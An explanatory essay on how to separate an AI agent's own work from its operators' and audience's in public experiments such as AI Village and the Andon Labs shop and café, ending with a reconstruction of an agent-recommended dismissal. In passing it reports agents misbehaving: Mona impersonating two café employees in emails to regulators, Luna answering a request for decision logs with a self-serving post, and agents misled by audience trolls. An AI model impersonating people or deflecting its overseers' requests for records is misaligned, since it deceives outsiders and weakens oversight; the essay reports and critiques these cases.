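# How to tell what an AI agent did itself in a public experiment, and what its operators and audience did

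## What public agent experiments are and where people enter them

In a public agent experiment, an AI system is given a goal, such as raising money for charity, running a shop or finishing a video game, and works towards it for days or months while people watch. In AI Village, a group of AI agents share a chat room and usually take on a new goal each week. In Project Vend and Andon Market, an agent runs a shop, and in Gemini Plays Pokémon, Google's Gemini model plays the video game. The organisers hope to see things that ordinary tests miss. As Tekofsky argues in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, standard benchmarks measure narrow skills in controlled settings. They don't show what an agent will do with a computer, an internet connection and a loosely defined goal.

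When an agent experiment moves from the laboratory into public, people's actions affect the result. Someone chose the agent's goal, someone fixed the software when it broke, and a stranger may have bought the T-shirt it was selling. If the agent then makes a profit, it is unclear how much of that profit came from its own work.

The operators are the people or the organisation in charge of the experiment. They set it up, pay for it, maintain it and can stop it. The audience is everyone outside that team who watches the agent, advises it, tries to trick it, donates or buys something.

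### How an agent works

An agent is a model and the software around it, which together can act repeatedly towards a goal. The model is a program of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, which takes in text and images and produces text. It cannot click a button or keep a diary by itself. The software around it, called the scaffold (some developers say "harness"), supplies the instructions, tools, memory and sometimes helper agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses much the same definition, describing an agent as a compound software system that contains one or more models and takes actions in an environment.

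The agent works in a loop of observing, deciding and acting. Binksmith describes one version in *How the AI Village works*. The scaffold assembles a prompt containing everything the model will see on that turn: standing instructions from the operators, the agent's own notes, recent chat messages and its latest actions. The model picks one tool from a menu, such as a click at certain coordinates or a message to the group. A server carries out the choice, takes a screenshot of the agent's computer and sends it to the model in a new prompt. One AI Village agent took 61,342 computer actions in 790 active hours, according to AI Digest's profile of it, *Claude Fable 5*.

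A model can take in only so much text at once, so every 40 actions the AI Village scaffold prompts the agent to write down what to remember, and a new session opens with those notes. When the notes grow too long, the agent shortens them and loses information in the process. It may forget, for example, that it has a Twitter account and never tweet again. Kozobarich, an outside observer of the project, noticed in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that after enough rounds of summary the agent still has its conclusion but no longer has the doubts that went with it. An agent's recollection is therefore weak evidence of who did what.

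People can enter this loop at nearly every point. They write the standing instructions, repair the tools and post messages that end up in the prompt.

### An ordinary day in AI Village

AI Village has run every weekday since April 2025. It began with four agents working about two hours a day. By 2026 Kozobarich counted 27 agents, and according to the AI Village newsletter they now work from 9am to 5pm Pacific time. By Monday 2 November 2026, each agent had been pursuing its own goal for nearly four months. That day Claude Opus 5.5, whose job was to find errors in machine-learning papers, noticed that two models had identical results in all 20 cells of a published table. It asked the operators for permission to email the lead author, and they agreed within three minutes. Another agent, Muse Wonder, added the 68th entry to its ledger of incidents involving rogue AI. GPT-6.1 Terra found a small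 graph that refuted a mathematical claim by Claude Opus 5, which then discovered that its own script had started counting one step too late and skipped the only counterexample. AI Digest, the research initiative that runs the project, publishes an account of each day, and that day's account mentions the operators only once, when they approve the email. A model writes these accounts, and they carry a warning about possible inaccuracies. The operators were more visible that Thursday, when they refused an email to a different researcher, advised writing only about larger issues and "at a much slower rate", and announced that the goal would end the next day.

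### The routes by which people shape a result

A run is one continuous attempt at a goal, from a stated starting state to a stated end. Before the agent's first action, the operators choose the goal, the model, the tools and the starting accounts. Each AI Village agent, for example, starts with a working Google account. Some agents have used theirs to sign in to Substack, Twitter and the merchandise service Printful, so an agent that "opened a shop by itself" did not have to handle the awkward step of getting a Google account.

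Once the run is under way, any act by an operator that changes what the agent knows, can do or does is an intervention, including refusing it permission to send an email. According to Binksmith, operators usually send one to four steering messages in a 20-hour week, besides the message that announces the goal. Even a short message can matter. In February 2026 the agents widely and wrongly believed that only administrators could switch on GitHub Pages, a service for publishing websites. AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* mentions in passing that a comment from the operators clarified that whoever created a project could do it.

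Operators can also change the scaffold, which affects every later turn of the loop. Claude Fable 5.1, an AI Village agent, studied 17 months of the project's logs and compared two ways of influencing the other agents. According to AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5.1*, 1,574 automated chat reminders had no lasting effect, while a single edit to the standing prompt raised the use of #-comments (notes in code for human readers) from 0% to 78% in three days. This is one agent's analysis, retold by another model, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the gap is very wide. Operators who want to rule out this kind of influence can commit in advance to leaving the scaffold alone, which makes the attempt a frozen run.

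A restart ends a run and begins a new one, with or without the agent's earlier memory. Saved notes can give an agent an advantage, just as a hand-drawn map of the maze helps someone who starts a video game over. AI Village has no clear example of a restart, but the closest is the change of goal, usually on a Monday, when the agents start a new task with all their old notes.

The audience contributes suggestions, which are messages that propose an action or supply information. *Introducing the AI Village*, by Binksmith, describes one from the project's first week. A viewer proposed a profile picture for the agents' Twitter account, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had ChatGPT draw the four agents in the style of Studio Ghibli. The organisers closed the chat to viewers after August 2025. Strangers can still email the agents, so Binksmith says only that the agents' strategies are "probably" their own invention.

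In the last route, people affect the outcome without going through the agent. A human-driven result is a part of the outcome that came from a human choice the agent did not cause, such as a donation from a fan of the project. Tekofsky reports in *More capable AI, less money raised* that people watching were the main source of donations in AI Village's 2025 fundraiser. Purchases are harder to classify. Claude Fable 5 ran a merchandise shop from July 2026 and reached roughly 20 orders and $360 in profit, mostly from people it had exchanged emails with. A sale is a result of the agent's work if those emails led the customer to buy, but it is much closer to a fan's donation if the customer wrote in because an AI shopkeeper sounded like fun and would have bought a shirt anyway.

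### What a contribution is worth

To decide between the two customers, we have to ask what would have happened otherwise. The counterfactual contribution of a person, a message or an agent is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a neighbour drives you to the station and you catch the 9:15 train. If you could have walked and caught the same train, the lift contributed nothing to your catching it, although the neighbour did all the driving. If walking would have made you late, you caught the train because of the lift. The lift is identical in both cases, so to tell them apart you need to know whether you could have walked there in time.

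Every public experiment has the same difficulty, because nobody observed the outcome without the helper. Contributions also overlap. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 was making word puzzles when a human called george, whom AI Digest elsewhere describes as an admin, reassigned it to mathematics. By that evening the agent had disproved seven conjectures, and by early November about 480. There would have been no disproofs without the agent, but without george's message it would probably have kept making word puzzles and produced few disproofs or none. Each contribution therefore accounts for nearly the whole result, and the two add up to far more than the total.

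### What "the agent did it" can mean

The mathematics case is confusing partly because "the agent did it" can mean any of several things: that the agent chose the goal, made the decision, carried out the act or caused the outcome. Claude Opus 5 plainly did the mathematics, but it did not choose mathematics as its goal.

In February 2026 the AI Village operators set the goal "Adopt a park and get it cleaned!". The agents went through public complaint records and picked Devoe Park in the Bronx, which had 260 complaints about litter, and Mission Dolores Park in San Francisco. They also wrote the articles, sign-up pages and emails. People picked up the litter and did much of the publicity. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* attributes the agents' success largely to human helpers, one of whom brought a group of her own.

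Who caused the outcome is harder to settle. The agents' formal requests for human help drew no response, but 13 volunteers signed up, and one of them said an article by the agents had caught their attention. The first documented clean-up took place in a Philadelphia park that was on nobody's list, after a volunteer read the agents' articles and went out on her own initiative. The agents may well have caused that clean-up, although they did not choose the park, decide on the clean-up or pick up any litter.

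Even when an agent chooses the group's goal, people may have decided that an agent should. AI Digest records that in one week of January 2026, the operators told the agents to elect a leader who would choose the goal, and the leader did so.

### Five levels of autonomy

Reports on agents often reduce all of this to the word "autonomous". Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy more exactly, as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement, and they distinguish five levels by the role the user still has.

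| Level | Role of the user | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and acts |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is blocked, for example to supply a password or sign off a consequential action |
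| 5 | Observer | Watches the activity logs and holds an emergency off-switch |

("Operator" at level 1 means a user who steers the work step by step, not the organisation behind an experiment.)

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one request, for a study of the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keep the model and tools the same. At level 1, the person searches for reports and the agent suggests search terms. At level 5, the agent delivers a finished report. Autonomy is thus separate from ability, and a mediocre agent that handles a simple chore unattended has more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before every action.

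AI Village does not fit fully into one level. Its operators act as approvers, level 4, for emails to strangers. For most other work they mostly watch, which looks like level 5, but they can post a message at any time, while a level 5 agent gives its user no means of input. The levels also describe an agent's design, and an agent designed to run alone may still have needed frequent help in practice. To measure that help as it happens, Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a standby user logs whatever aid the agent needs. They define a user as whoever issues the initial request, so the levels do not cover viewers who suggest ideas to the agent.

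### Errors in both directions

Unrecorded help makes an agent look more able than it is. During the 2025 fundraiser, Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted an email to thank donors and invented an address to send it to. A human had to point out that the address did not exist and that debugging would not solve the problem, as Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap*. If the record left out that remark, the agent would seem to have noticed its own mistake.

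Unrecorded interference has the opposite effect. Viewers of the same fundraiser got one agent to watch cat videos and another to give maths lessons in Spanish. During a contest in the summer of 2025 to run the most profitable merchandise shop, the agents fell for what AI Digest calls "elaborate troll campaigns about surging squirrel stocks". Anyone who saw only the sales figures would blame the lost hours on the agents' poor business sense. A record should show that the agents were fooled, which is a real weakness but a different one from being unable to run a shop.

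Operators can also interfere unintentionally. In August 2026, an automatic system in AI Village for prompting idle agents misfired more than 40 times, often at agents that were waiting on purpose, until the operators switched it off. If a company relies on a record that overstates what an agent did itself, it may give the agent work that needs supervision. A regulator may prepare for a weaker system than it will face if the record understates what the agent did.

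## Stating the claim and recording what the operators fixed beforehand

To check whether an agent succeeded, an outsider first needs to know what its operators say it did and what they decided before it started. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup founded in 2023, gives AI agents real businesses to manage. Two of these businesses show how much a short claim can leave out. Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district that sells books, games and candles, opened in April 2026 under Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude. Andon Café opened in Stockholm the same month under Mona, an agent that at first ran on Google's Gemini.

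### Splitting up the headline

Mona "handles everything from hiring staff to ordering supplies", according to Farrant (2026), in *Would you take orders from a chatbot?* Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) gives Luna a grander title, describing it as effectively the chief executive, and Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market* uses the title without qualification. The Andon Market website calls the shop "AI-owned", and Luna signs there as "Owner". Being the owner is different from being the chief executive, who answers to the owner and doesn't bear the losses as an owner does. The website is wrong about the ownership, since Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Andon Labs owns the shop.

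The claim "An AI runs this shop" is harder to check because "runs" covers several facts at once. It helps to ask six questions about a single decision, such as Luna's order of tinned seafood in its first two weeks of trading.

1. **Who chose the goal?** Andon Labs decided that there would be a shop. Luna decided what sort of shop.
2. **Who made the decision?** Luna did. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, the agent wrote that no human approved the order first.
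3. **Who carried it out?** Luna arranged the purchase, but stocking the shelves is a job for the human staff.
4. **Who could have vetoed it?** Andon Labs, which supplied both the company card and the software.
5. **Who paid?** Andon Labs again.
6. **Who bore the legal duties?** If a tin had made a customer ill, the obvious party to sue would have been Andon Labs, as the owner.

It is hard to think of a message that would refute the headline "an AI runs this shop", but it can now be restated as a claim that can be checked: "In its first two weeks, Luna chose the shop's stock without prior human approval, using Andon Labs' money, while employees did the physical work." A single message in which a human approved an order beforehand would refute the first part of this claim.

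The questions work best on kinds of decision, such as stock, prices or hiring, because counting individual decisions overstates the role of whoever makes the most small ones. Luna wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. That may well be true, but choosing the premises was a single decision that fixed the shop's location and much of its costs for three years.

### What Andon Labs settled in advance

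For the San Francisco shop, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and told Luna to "do whatever it wanted with it", according to the company's launch post, which Blooloop quotes. Andon Labs also gave Luna a company card, a phone number, email, internet access and a view through the security cameras. Luna's own list of its tools also includes a bank account, sales data, and systems for buying stock and scheduling staff.

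Mona's instructions were more specific. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told Brooks (2026), in *The barista is human*, that the team asked Mona to try to run the café profitably, to be friendly and easygoing, and to work out operational details by itself but ask for new tools if it needed them. The operators therefore expected to extend the scaffold during the run rather than keep it frozen, and an outsider would need a list of the tools Mona had on the first day to see what they added later.

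Andon Labs also chose the type of business, which may have affected the results as much as anything the agents did. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said that the agents do better in simpler operations and that vending machines suit them best. An agent running a shop or café has to deal with contractors, staff and city regulators. An agent that loses money running a café might have made a profit from a vending machine, using the same model and taking the same care.

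Operators should write all this down before opening day, because details quickly become uncertain. Brooks reported in May that the café's original budget was a little over $21,000. In June, Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) gave the starting stake as 300,000 kronor, or about $28,000. Andon Labs may have added money in between, or the two figures may count different things. If it did add money, the café was losing it faster than either report suggests. A dated record of the starting sum and every later payment would explain the difference.

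### Who decided what

The table divides the main decisions in the two businesses among the parties.

| Matter | Andon Labs | Luna or Mona | Staff and outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Chose to open a shop and a café, and signed the leases | Luna designed the shop's interior | |
| Goal | Told Mona to seek a profit; gave Luna a free hand | Worked out what the goal required | |
| Money and tools | Supplied both | Spent the money; reported faults and asked for tools | |
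| Stock and suppliers | | Luna chose products and made deals with local artists; Mona opened accounts with wholesalers | Staff shelved goods and objected to some orders |
| Prices | | Set them | |
| Hiring | Became the formal employer of the shop's staff | Advertised, interviewed and chose | Applicants decided whether to work for an AI |
| Permits and utilities (café) | | Mona obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and arranged electricity and internet | City authorities granted the permits |
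| Daily service | An employee living near the café helped with the till and technical problems | Messaged staff and set schedules | Staff made coffee and served customers |
| Choice of model | Replaced Gemini with GPT 5.5 at the café | | |

The agents' column is impressive, because opening a café in a foreign city involves a lot of tedious correspondence and Mona did much of it. But the evidence is better for some rows than for others. For hiring, there is an independent witness. Kajetan Grzelczak, the barista, told Nextgov/FCW that he answered a LinkedIn advertisement with an opening statement that an AI was in charge of recruitment. He was one of about 30 applicants, some of whom had doctorates, and Mona interviewed him on a video call with audio only.

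The evidence on stock orders in San Francisco is weaker because it rests on Luna's own account. A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, had asked for logs separating human decisions from the AI's, and Luna responded with a post describing its work instead. The description is at least specific. Luna said it sent problems it could not solve, such as a broken checkout tool, to "the Board", apparently its name for the operators. It then argued that the real question was whether it "owns the outcomes". That doesn't answer the commenter's question, and Luna's claim to own the outcomes is doubtful because Andon Labs pays if the shop fails.

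Andon Labs may also have had power over a decision even where the cell under its name is empty, because an unused veto leaves no trace. If an operator read an order before it went out and let it pass, Luna still made the decision, but a person had the chance to catch a bad one. An outsider would therefore want to know which actions waited for approval, which ones an operator saw in time to stop, and which ones the operators learned of later. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona impersonated two employees of the café in emails to city regulators. Either nobody at Andon Labs checked those emails before they went out, or somebody did and allowed them.

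The staff influenced decisions too. Andon Labs, quoted in Willison (2026), reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Grzelczak also persuaded Mona to stop having sandwiches made in advance, because they went bad before anyone bought them. If a record listed only the final decisions, readers would credit Mona with that change.

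### "Zero human decision-makers"

In June 2026 Lichtenberg reported in *Fortune* that Andon Labs' agents were hiring staff, managing supply chains and passing labour inspections "without a single human decision-maker". Lukas Petersson's own phrase was zero human "decision-makers". The claim is false if a decision-maker is anyone whose choices shape the business, because people chose the premises, the budget and the model, and an Andon Labs employee was on call for the till. If the term covers only someone who approves each order and each price, the claim is roughly consistent with what Luna and the café's barista have described. However, in August Luna decided to dismiss a shop worker only after a nudge from the operators, which counts against even this narrower reading.

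People also set the basic terms of employment for the shop's staff before Luna hired anyone. Lichtenberg's article says the two full-time workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay, fair wages and full legal protection. Luna can pick the staff, but it can't leave them unpaid. Andon Labs' stated reason was that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", and it added "For now."

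Founder Lukas Petersson has given further reasons for caution. He said that developers increasingly train models to be ruthless in pursuit of goals, and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them (remarks from *Inc.*, repeated in Barmann (2026), *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*). According to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, he also worries that the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's behaviour doesn't cover AIs as employers of humans. If so, a guarantee that holds whatever the agent decides is a sensible precaution. It also fits the company's outlook, because a contract protects workers without anyone having to review each of the agent's decisions. *Andon Labs*, the startup's profile at its investor Y Combinator, promises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that humans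 in the loop provide "a mirage". That ambition is also a reason to read the "zero" claim carefully.

The Stockholm café passed its labour inspection, and Mona's work on permits and staffing may have helped. But inspectors assess the whole workplace, including whatever the company behind it has arranged. Brooks also found that Mona often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which Swedish employers are not supposed to do. Passing therefore shows that the whole arrangement was acceptable, but an agent left to itself might not have met the rules.

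An agent can't take on the legal duties of "running" a business. Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked Brooks who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. An agent can't be sued or pay damages itself, so some person or company has to be legally responsible for the food, and a claim about an AI-run business should name that party.

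### The results so far

The café's first results produced opposite headlines. It opened on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today (2026), and took in 44,000 kronor, about $4,659, in two weeks. PYMNTS ran a headline saying "Business Boomed", based on sales alone. On 11 May Brooks reported sales of just over $5,700, with less than $5,000 left of the original budget. A day later Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, used the same figures under a headline about Gemini driving the business to ruin, based on the shrinking bank balance.

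Neither figure is a profit or a loss. Landymore wrote that the café had burned through more than $16,000, which is how much the balance fell. If the sales revenue went back into the same account, the café had spent more than $21,700 (the $21,000 budget plus $5,700 in sales, minus the $5,000 that remained). Brooks added that much of this went to one-time set-up costs, which a new café under a human manager would have had too.

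By June, a screen on the café's wall showed 18,486 kronor left out of 300,000, down 93.8% since 15 March. That period includes the month before the café opened, when Mona could spend money but had nothing to sell. On the day the Nextgov/FCW columnist visited, the balance had dropped by another 715 kronor before lunch, and most of the menu was unavailable.

The later financial reports are no better. In September Andon Labs acknowledged that both the shop and the café were losing money and cited high rents and the wages of human staff, according to technews (2026), in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, a Japanese summary of the company's post. The company added that the agents' management had improved with each new model and that it expected both businesses to become profitable. In August, a shop employee had told Pirate Wires that Luna's failure to make money worried him more than the dismissal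 of his colleague. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reported on 12 November that the café's customers had made fewer than ten purchases on most days that month. On many of those days, the token costs alone (the fees for the text that Mona's model reads and writes) equalled or exceeded the café's revenue.

### Which costs belong in the accounts

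The profit an experiment reports depends heavily on which bills the operators include. An invented shop, for example, might have a three-year lease and monthly sales of $10,000.

| Cost for the month | Amount | Result after this cost |
|---|---|---|
| Goods sold | $4,500 | $5,500 profit |
| Rent | $6,000 | $500 loss |
| Staff wages | $7,000 | $7,500 loss |
| Model use | $900 | $8,400 loss |
| Operator labour: 15 hours at $80 | $1,200 | $9,600 loss |
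| Share of a $36,000 set-up cost, spread over the lease | $1,000 | $10,600 loss |

An operator who stops after the first line can announce a profit of $5,500, and may not notice the mistake if they pay the rent from another account. The balance on the café's wall has the same weakness, because visitors can't tell from it which bills Andon Labs pays elsewhere. Charging the whole $36,000 in set-up costs to the first month would instead make the shop look far worse than it was.

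Operator labour is the easiest cost to forget, because the operators already have salaries. In its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs wrote that none of its earlier agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" from its team. If one had made a small profit, the accounts would still have needed a charge for that help. The fair charge is the number of hours worked multiplied by the hourly cost of hiring someone to do the same work.

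Some of those hours belong to the research, because Andon Labs' staff also study the agents' behaviour and write about it. To separate them, one can ask whether an owner with no interest in AI research would have had to spend the same hour. Such an owner would have had to repair the checkout tool, but not write a blog post about the repair. An hour spent improving the agent's memory is harder to classify, because it helps both this shop and every later shop that uses the same software. Operators could count it as set-up time and divide it among several businesses, provided they say so.

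### Customers who came because of the AI

Revenue is also hard to attribute to the agent, because an AI-run shop attracts press coverage that an ordinary boutique would not normally get. Within weeks of opening, Andon Market was on the front page of *The New York Times*, and its website now displays that article along with coverage by *USA Today*, NBC News and the local station KRON4. Barmann admitted to "playing into the hand" of Andon Labs by writing an article about the shop. Journalists can also be customers. The Nextgov/FCW columnist bought an oat-milk latte at the café, and Mona got that sale because it is an AI.

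It is unclear how many other sales are like that one. Business Today claims that most of the café's customers have no idea that its manager is an AI. But Brooks, who went there, found that many were amused to have an AI manager, and the café has a telephone on which customers can question Mona. Luna acknowledged in April that curiosity brought some customers to the shop, but said that only quality would bring them back.

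The café's figures are consistent with curiosity wearing off. It took in an average of about 3,100 kronor a day in its first two weeks. In November it had fewer than ten purchases a day, so the average purchase would have had to exceed 300 kronor to match that, an unlikely amount for a café. But the weather, the missing menu items and the change of model could each explain part of the decline. To separate these causes, an outsider would need daily sales figures, the dates of major press coverage and some count of returning customers.

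Publicity can turn an agent's mistakes into an attraction. The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers can see them. Buying 120 eggs for a café without a stove would normally just waste money, but these eggs became a display and a press story, and may have sold some coffee.

Finally, the operators gain from the attention even when the business doesn't. Barmann describes Andon Market as having no clear purpose beyond marketing for the startup, while Lukas Petersson, according to Sources, says it should make the public think about what is coming while people can still shape it. The founders told Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) that they don't want to build a worldwide chain of such shops. Either purpose would give Andon Labs a reason to keep paying the rent on a shop that loses money. Three years of survival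 would therefore be weaker evidence that Andon Market had covered its costs than it would be for an ordinary boutique.

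## Logging interventions during the run

Andon Labs had arranged the lease, the money and the tools before Luna opened its shop in San Francisco. Its staff could still change what happened afterwards with a single message. An outsider needs an event log to know how often they did so and how much it mattered. This log is a dated list of interventions that the operators write as they go.

### What to write down

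Each entry should give the time, who acted, what the agent was doing, what the person said or changed, and what happened next. Suppose an agent that sells second-hand books can't upload a photo to its website. A useful entry might read: "14:10. Operator. Agent had failed to upload a photo 11 times. Operator wrote: 'The site rejects files over 2 MB.' Agent shrank the photo and listed the book at 14:16."

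This shows that the agent was stuck, the operator supplied one fact, and the agent worked out the rest. The entry "helped with upload" could also mean that the operator uploaded the photo. Operators should copy their messages word for word, because a paraphrase can make a pointed remark sound neutral. They should also record what happened next, because some interventions, like the automated reminders in AI Village, achieve nothing.

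A log is more useful if it also records who asked for the help. In its vending-machine business, Andon Labs may restock a machine or assist with an order for a fee when an agent requests it. An agent that learns of an empty shelf and pays someone to fill it has dealt with the problem. If an operator notices the shelf first, the agent has missed the problem, even though the same person does the same restocking.

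The operators should also log when the agent doesn't take a step that its own rules call for. Otherwise, a reader of the log can't tell a month of neglect from one in which everything ran smoothly.

### A scale of strength

Interventions differ in how much of the work they leave to the agent. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, using the example of an employee who keeps arriving late.

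| Strength | Example | What the agent still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | "How is staffing going this month?" | Notice the problem, find the rule, choose a response |
| Reminder | "You wrote an attendance policy. Look it up." | Apply the rule, choose a response |
| Leading question | "Is this person really right for the job?" | Find reasons, agree or disagree |
| Instruction | "Dismiss this employee." | Carry it out |
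| Doing the act | The operator dismisses the employee | Nothing |

Operators can tell a leading question from a neutral one by showing the message to a stranger and asking which answer the operator was hoping for. If the stranger can guess, the question was leading. The grades only rank interventions by strength, so averaging them makes no sense, and three reminders don't add up to an instruction. Operators can instead report how many interventions they made at each strength.

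Timing can move a message up the scale. A reminder that arrives just after an agent has made a proposal may work as a rejection. Similarly, a teacher who asks "Are you sure?" before a pupil answers is encouraging care, but most pupils who hear it straight after answering take it to mean that they got it wrong.

Reviews need a column of their own, because an operator who reads a proposal and lets it pass has not pushed the agent anywhere.

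### The dismissal at Andon Market

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that, to its knowledge, an AI boss had fired a human employee for the first time. Most of the coverage described the firing just as briefly. Perrigo (2026) reported the story for *TIME* in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, says, "The AI fired a human employee for repeated lateness". The summary of KQED's later radio report, *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, opens with much the same claim.

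Andon Labs' own post of 14 August was more modest. The company wrote that "we had to remind her to act", as quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), a reprint of a report from *Inc.* That article also gives the wording of two of the operators' prompts. TechFeed, a Japanese site, summarises an article in *The Decoder* that sets out the other steps. Put together as a log, the episode looks like this:

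| When | Who acted | What happened | What followed | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six days before hiring | Luna | Wrote a handbook: three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness can bring dismissal | The handbook "disappeared" from its memory | |
| Over 23 shifts | Employee | Arrived late 17 times, once opening the shop 68 minutes late | Luna formally recorded 6 of these and let 11 pass | Omission by the agent |
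| No date given | Operators | Told Luna to do "a deep memory search" | Luna found the handbook | Reminder |
| No date given | Operators | Asked Luna to think about whether the employee was "really the right fit" | Unclear | Leading question |
| No date given | Luna | Proposed only a warning | The operators replied | |
| No date given | Operators | Said that formal talks, including a written warning, had already taken place | Luna checked the whole record and recommended dismissal | Reminder, after a milder proposal |
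| No date given | Operators | Reviewed the recommendation | They accepted it | Review |
| July or August | A human | Carried out the dismissal | The employee lost the job | Doing the act |

Luna first proposed a warning, which would have let the employee keep the job if the operators had accepted it. TechFeed describes it as a verbal warning. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a commentary on *TIME*'s report, calls it a formal warning, which is a different step in a disciplinary process.

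The accounts differ more seriously on what changed that answer. In TechFeed's version, the operators supplied a missing fact, the earlier formal talks. Luna then listed the lateness, breaches of the spending rules, ignored instructions and general unreliability. It recommended dismissal, with a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. In LobsterBlog's version, Luna complied only after a manager made clear that he or she wanted termination, which would make the message effectively an instruction. LobsterBlog is arguing a thesis about human control, so its paraphrase deserves less weight. But TechFeed also reports that the operators' first prompt told Luna to search its memory for the handbook and the grounds for dismissal. If so, the operators had mentioned dismissal before Luna proposed anything, and the "reminder" in the table was already leading.

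It is also unclear whether the operators asked the "right fit" question before or after Luna proposed a warning. Either Luna chose leniency despite a leading question, or the operators were questioning an answer they had just received. Timestamps for the question and the proposal would show which happened.

It is also unclear whether the earlier warnings were ever given. TechFeed reports that in Andon Labs' first study of its AI bosses, Luna and Mona (the agent at the Stockholm café) issued no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. But the operators told Luna that a written warning already existed, and The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes months of progressive warnings and extra training. Both accounts can be true if the warnings came after the period the first study covered. If no warning existed, Luna recommended dismissal based on false information from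 its operators.

The reports also disagree about which model Luna ran on. The Star and TechFeed say Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web says Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.8 is more likely, and The Next Web may have used an older description of the shop. *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (Andon Labs, 2026) appeared in late May, almost two months after the shop opened, so Opus 4.8 probably replaced an earlier model during the run. In that case, one model may have written the handbook and another may have lost track of it. A log that named the model in every entry would show whether this happened.

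### Who decided to dismiss the employee

There is a reasonable case for crediting Luna. The policy was its own, the employee was late for most shifts, and co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human manager would have acted much earlier. On this view, the operators only made up for Luna's faulty memory, as an assistant might put the right file on a manager's desk.

Much of managing people is remembering the rules and noticing when someone breaks them. The operators chose the employee, the moment and the question, and then challenged the answer. In April, when someone asked whether it could fire people, Luna had written in Andon Market's blog post that it would first work with an employee who performed badly. Nothing in the published record suggests it was about to do otherwise.

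Luna could act on an immediate problem. When the same employee announced a trip to the shops that would have left nobody in charge, Luna replied "STOP", according to Barmann. But it did not connect one late shift with the next over several weeks, and the operators did that for it. An accurate version of the headline would be: "After at least three prompts from its operators, Luna recommended dismissing an employee under a policy it had written, and people approved the dismissal and carried it out."

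The human's role in the last step takes little credit away from Luna. Pirate Wires reports that Luna thought it best to break the news in a conversation, which meant a human had to do it. It is normal for a manager to delegate a task to someone better placed to do it.

### What the replays can show

Andon Labs also gave the scenario to seven models, three times each. According to TechFeed, four recommended dismissal every time and GPT-5.6 Terra never did. A user on X predicted that GPT-4o, an older model, would keep the employee. When Andon Labs tested it, it chose dismissal in 20% of runs. The company concluded that the most advanced models would have agreed with Luna and that weaker ones would have hesitated more.

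Three runs per model are too few to rank the models, but the models probably do differ in how readily they recommend dismissing the employee. A model that recommends dismissal half the time has a one-in-eight chance of doing so in all three runs, and the same chance of never doing so. Seven such models would on average produce fewer than two unanimous results, and Andon Labs got at least five.

If the replays kept the operators' prompts, they tested what a model does once someone has pointed it to the rule, the employee and the question of fit. The results still suggest that Luna's recommendation was not a quirk of one model, and that the prompts did not force it, since GPT-4o usually didn't follow them. TechFeed links GPT-4o's leniency to its reputation for sycophancy, or agreeing too readily with users. That explanation is odd, because a sycophantic model should have followed the operators'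 hints. Perhaps the hints were weaker than they look, or GPT-4o's leniency extended to the employee it was reading about.

Replays of this kind can't show whether any model would have acted without a prompt, because they begin after the agent has let weeks of lateness pass. The best evidence is the agents' own history. Besides the 27 late arrivals that drew no warning, Luna and Mona approved all 26 requests for time off in Andon Labs' first study.

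Andon Labs would have to vary the wording to measure its effect. It could give each model the same staff records with a neutral request to review the month, then with only the reminder, then with a question that favors keeping the employee, such as "Could this employee improve with more support?" If a model recommended dismissal every time, the leading question would have had little effect on its recommendation.

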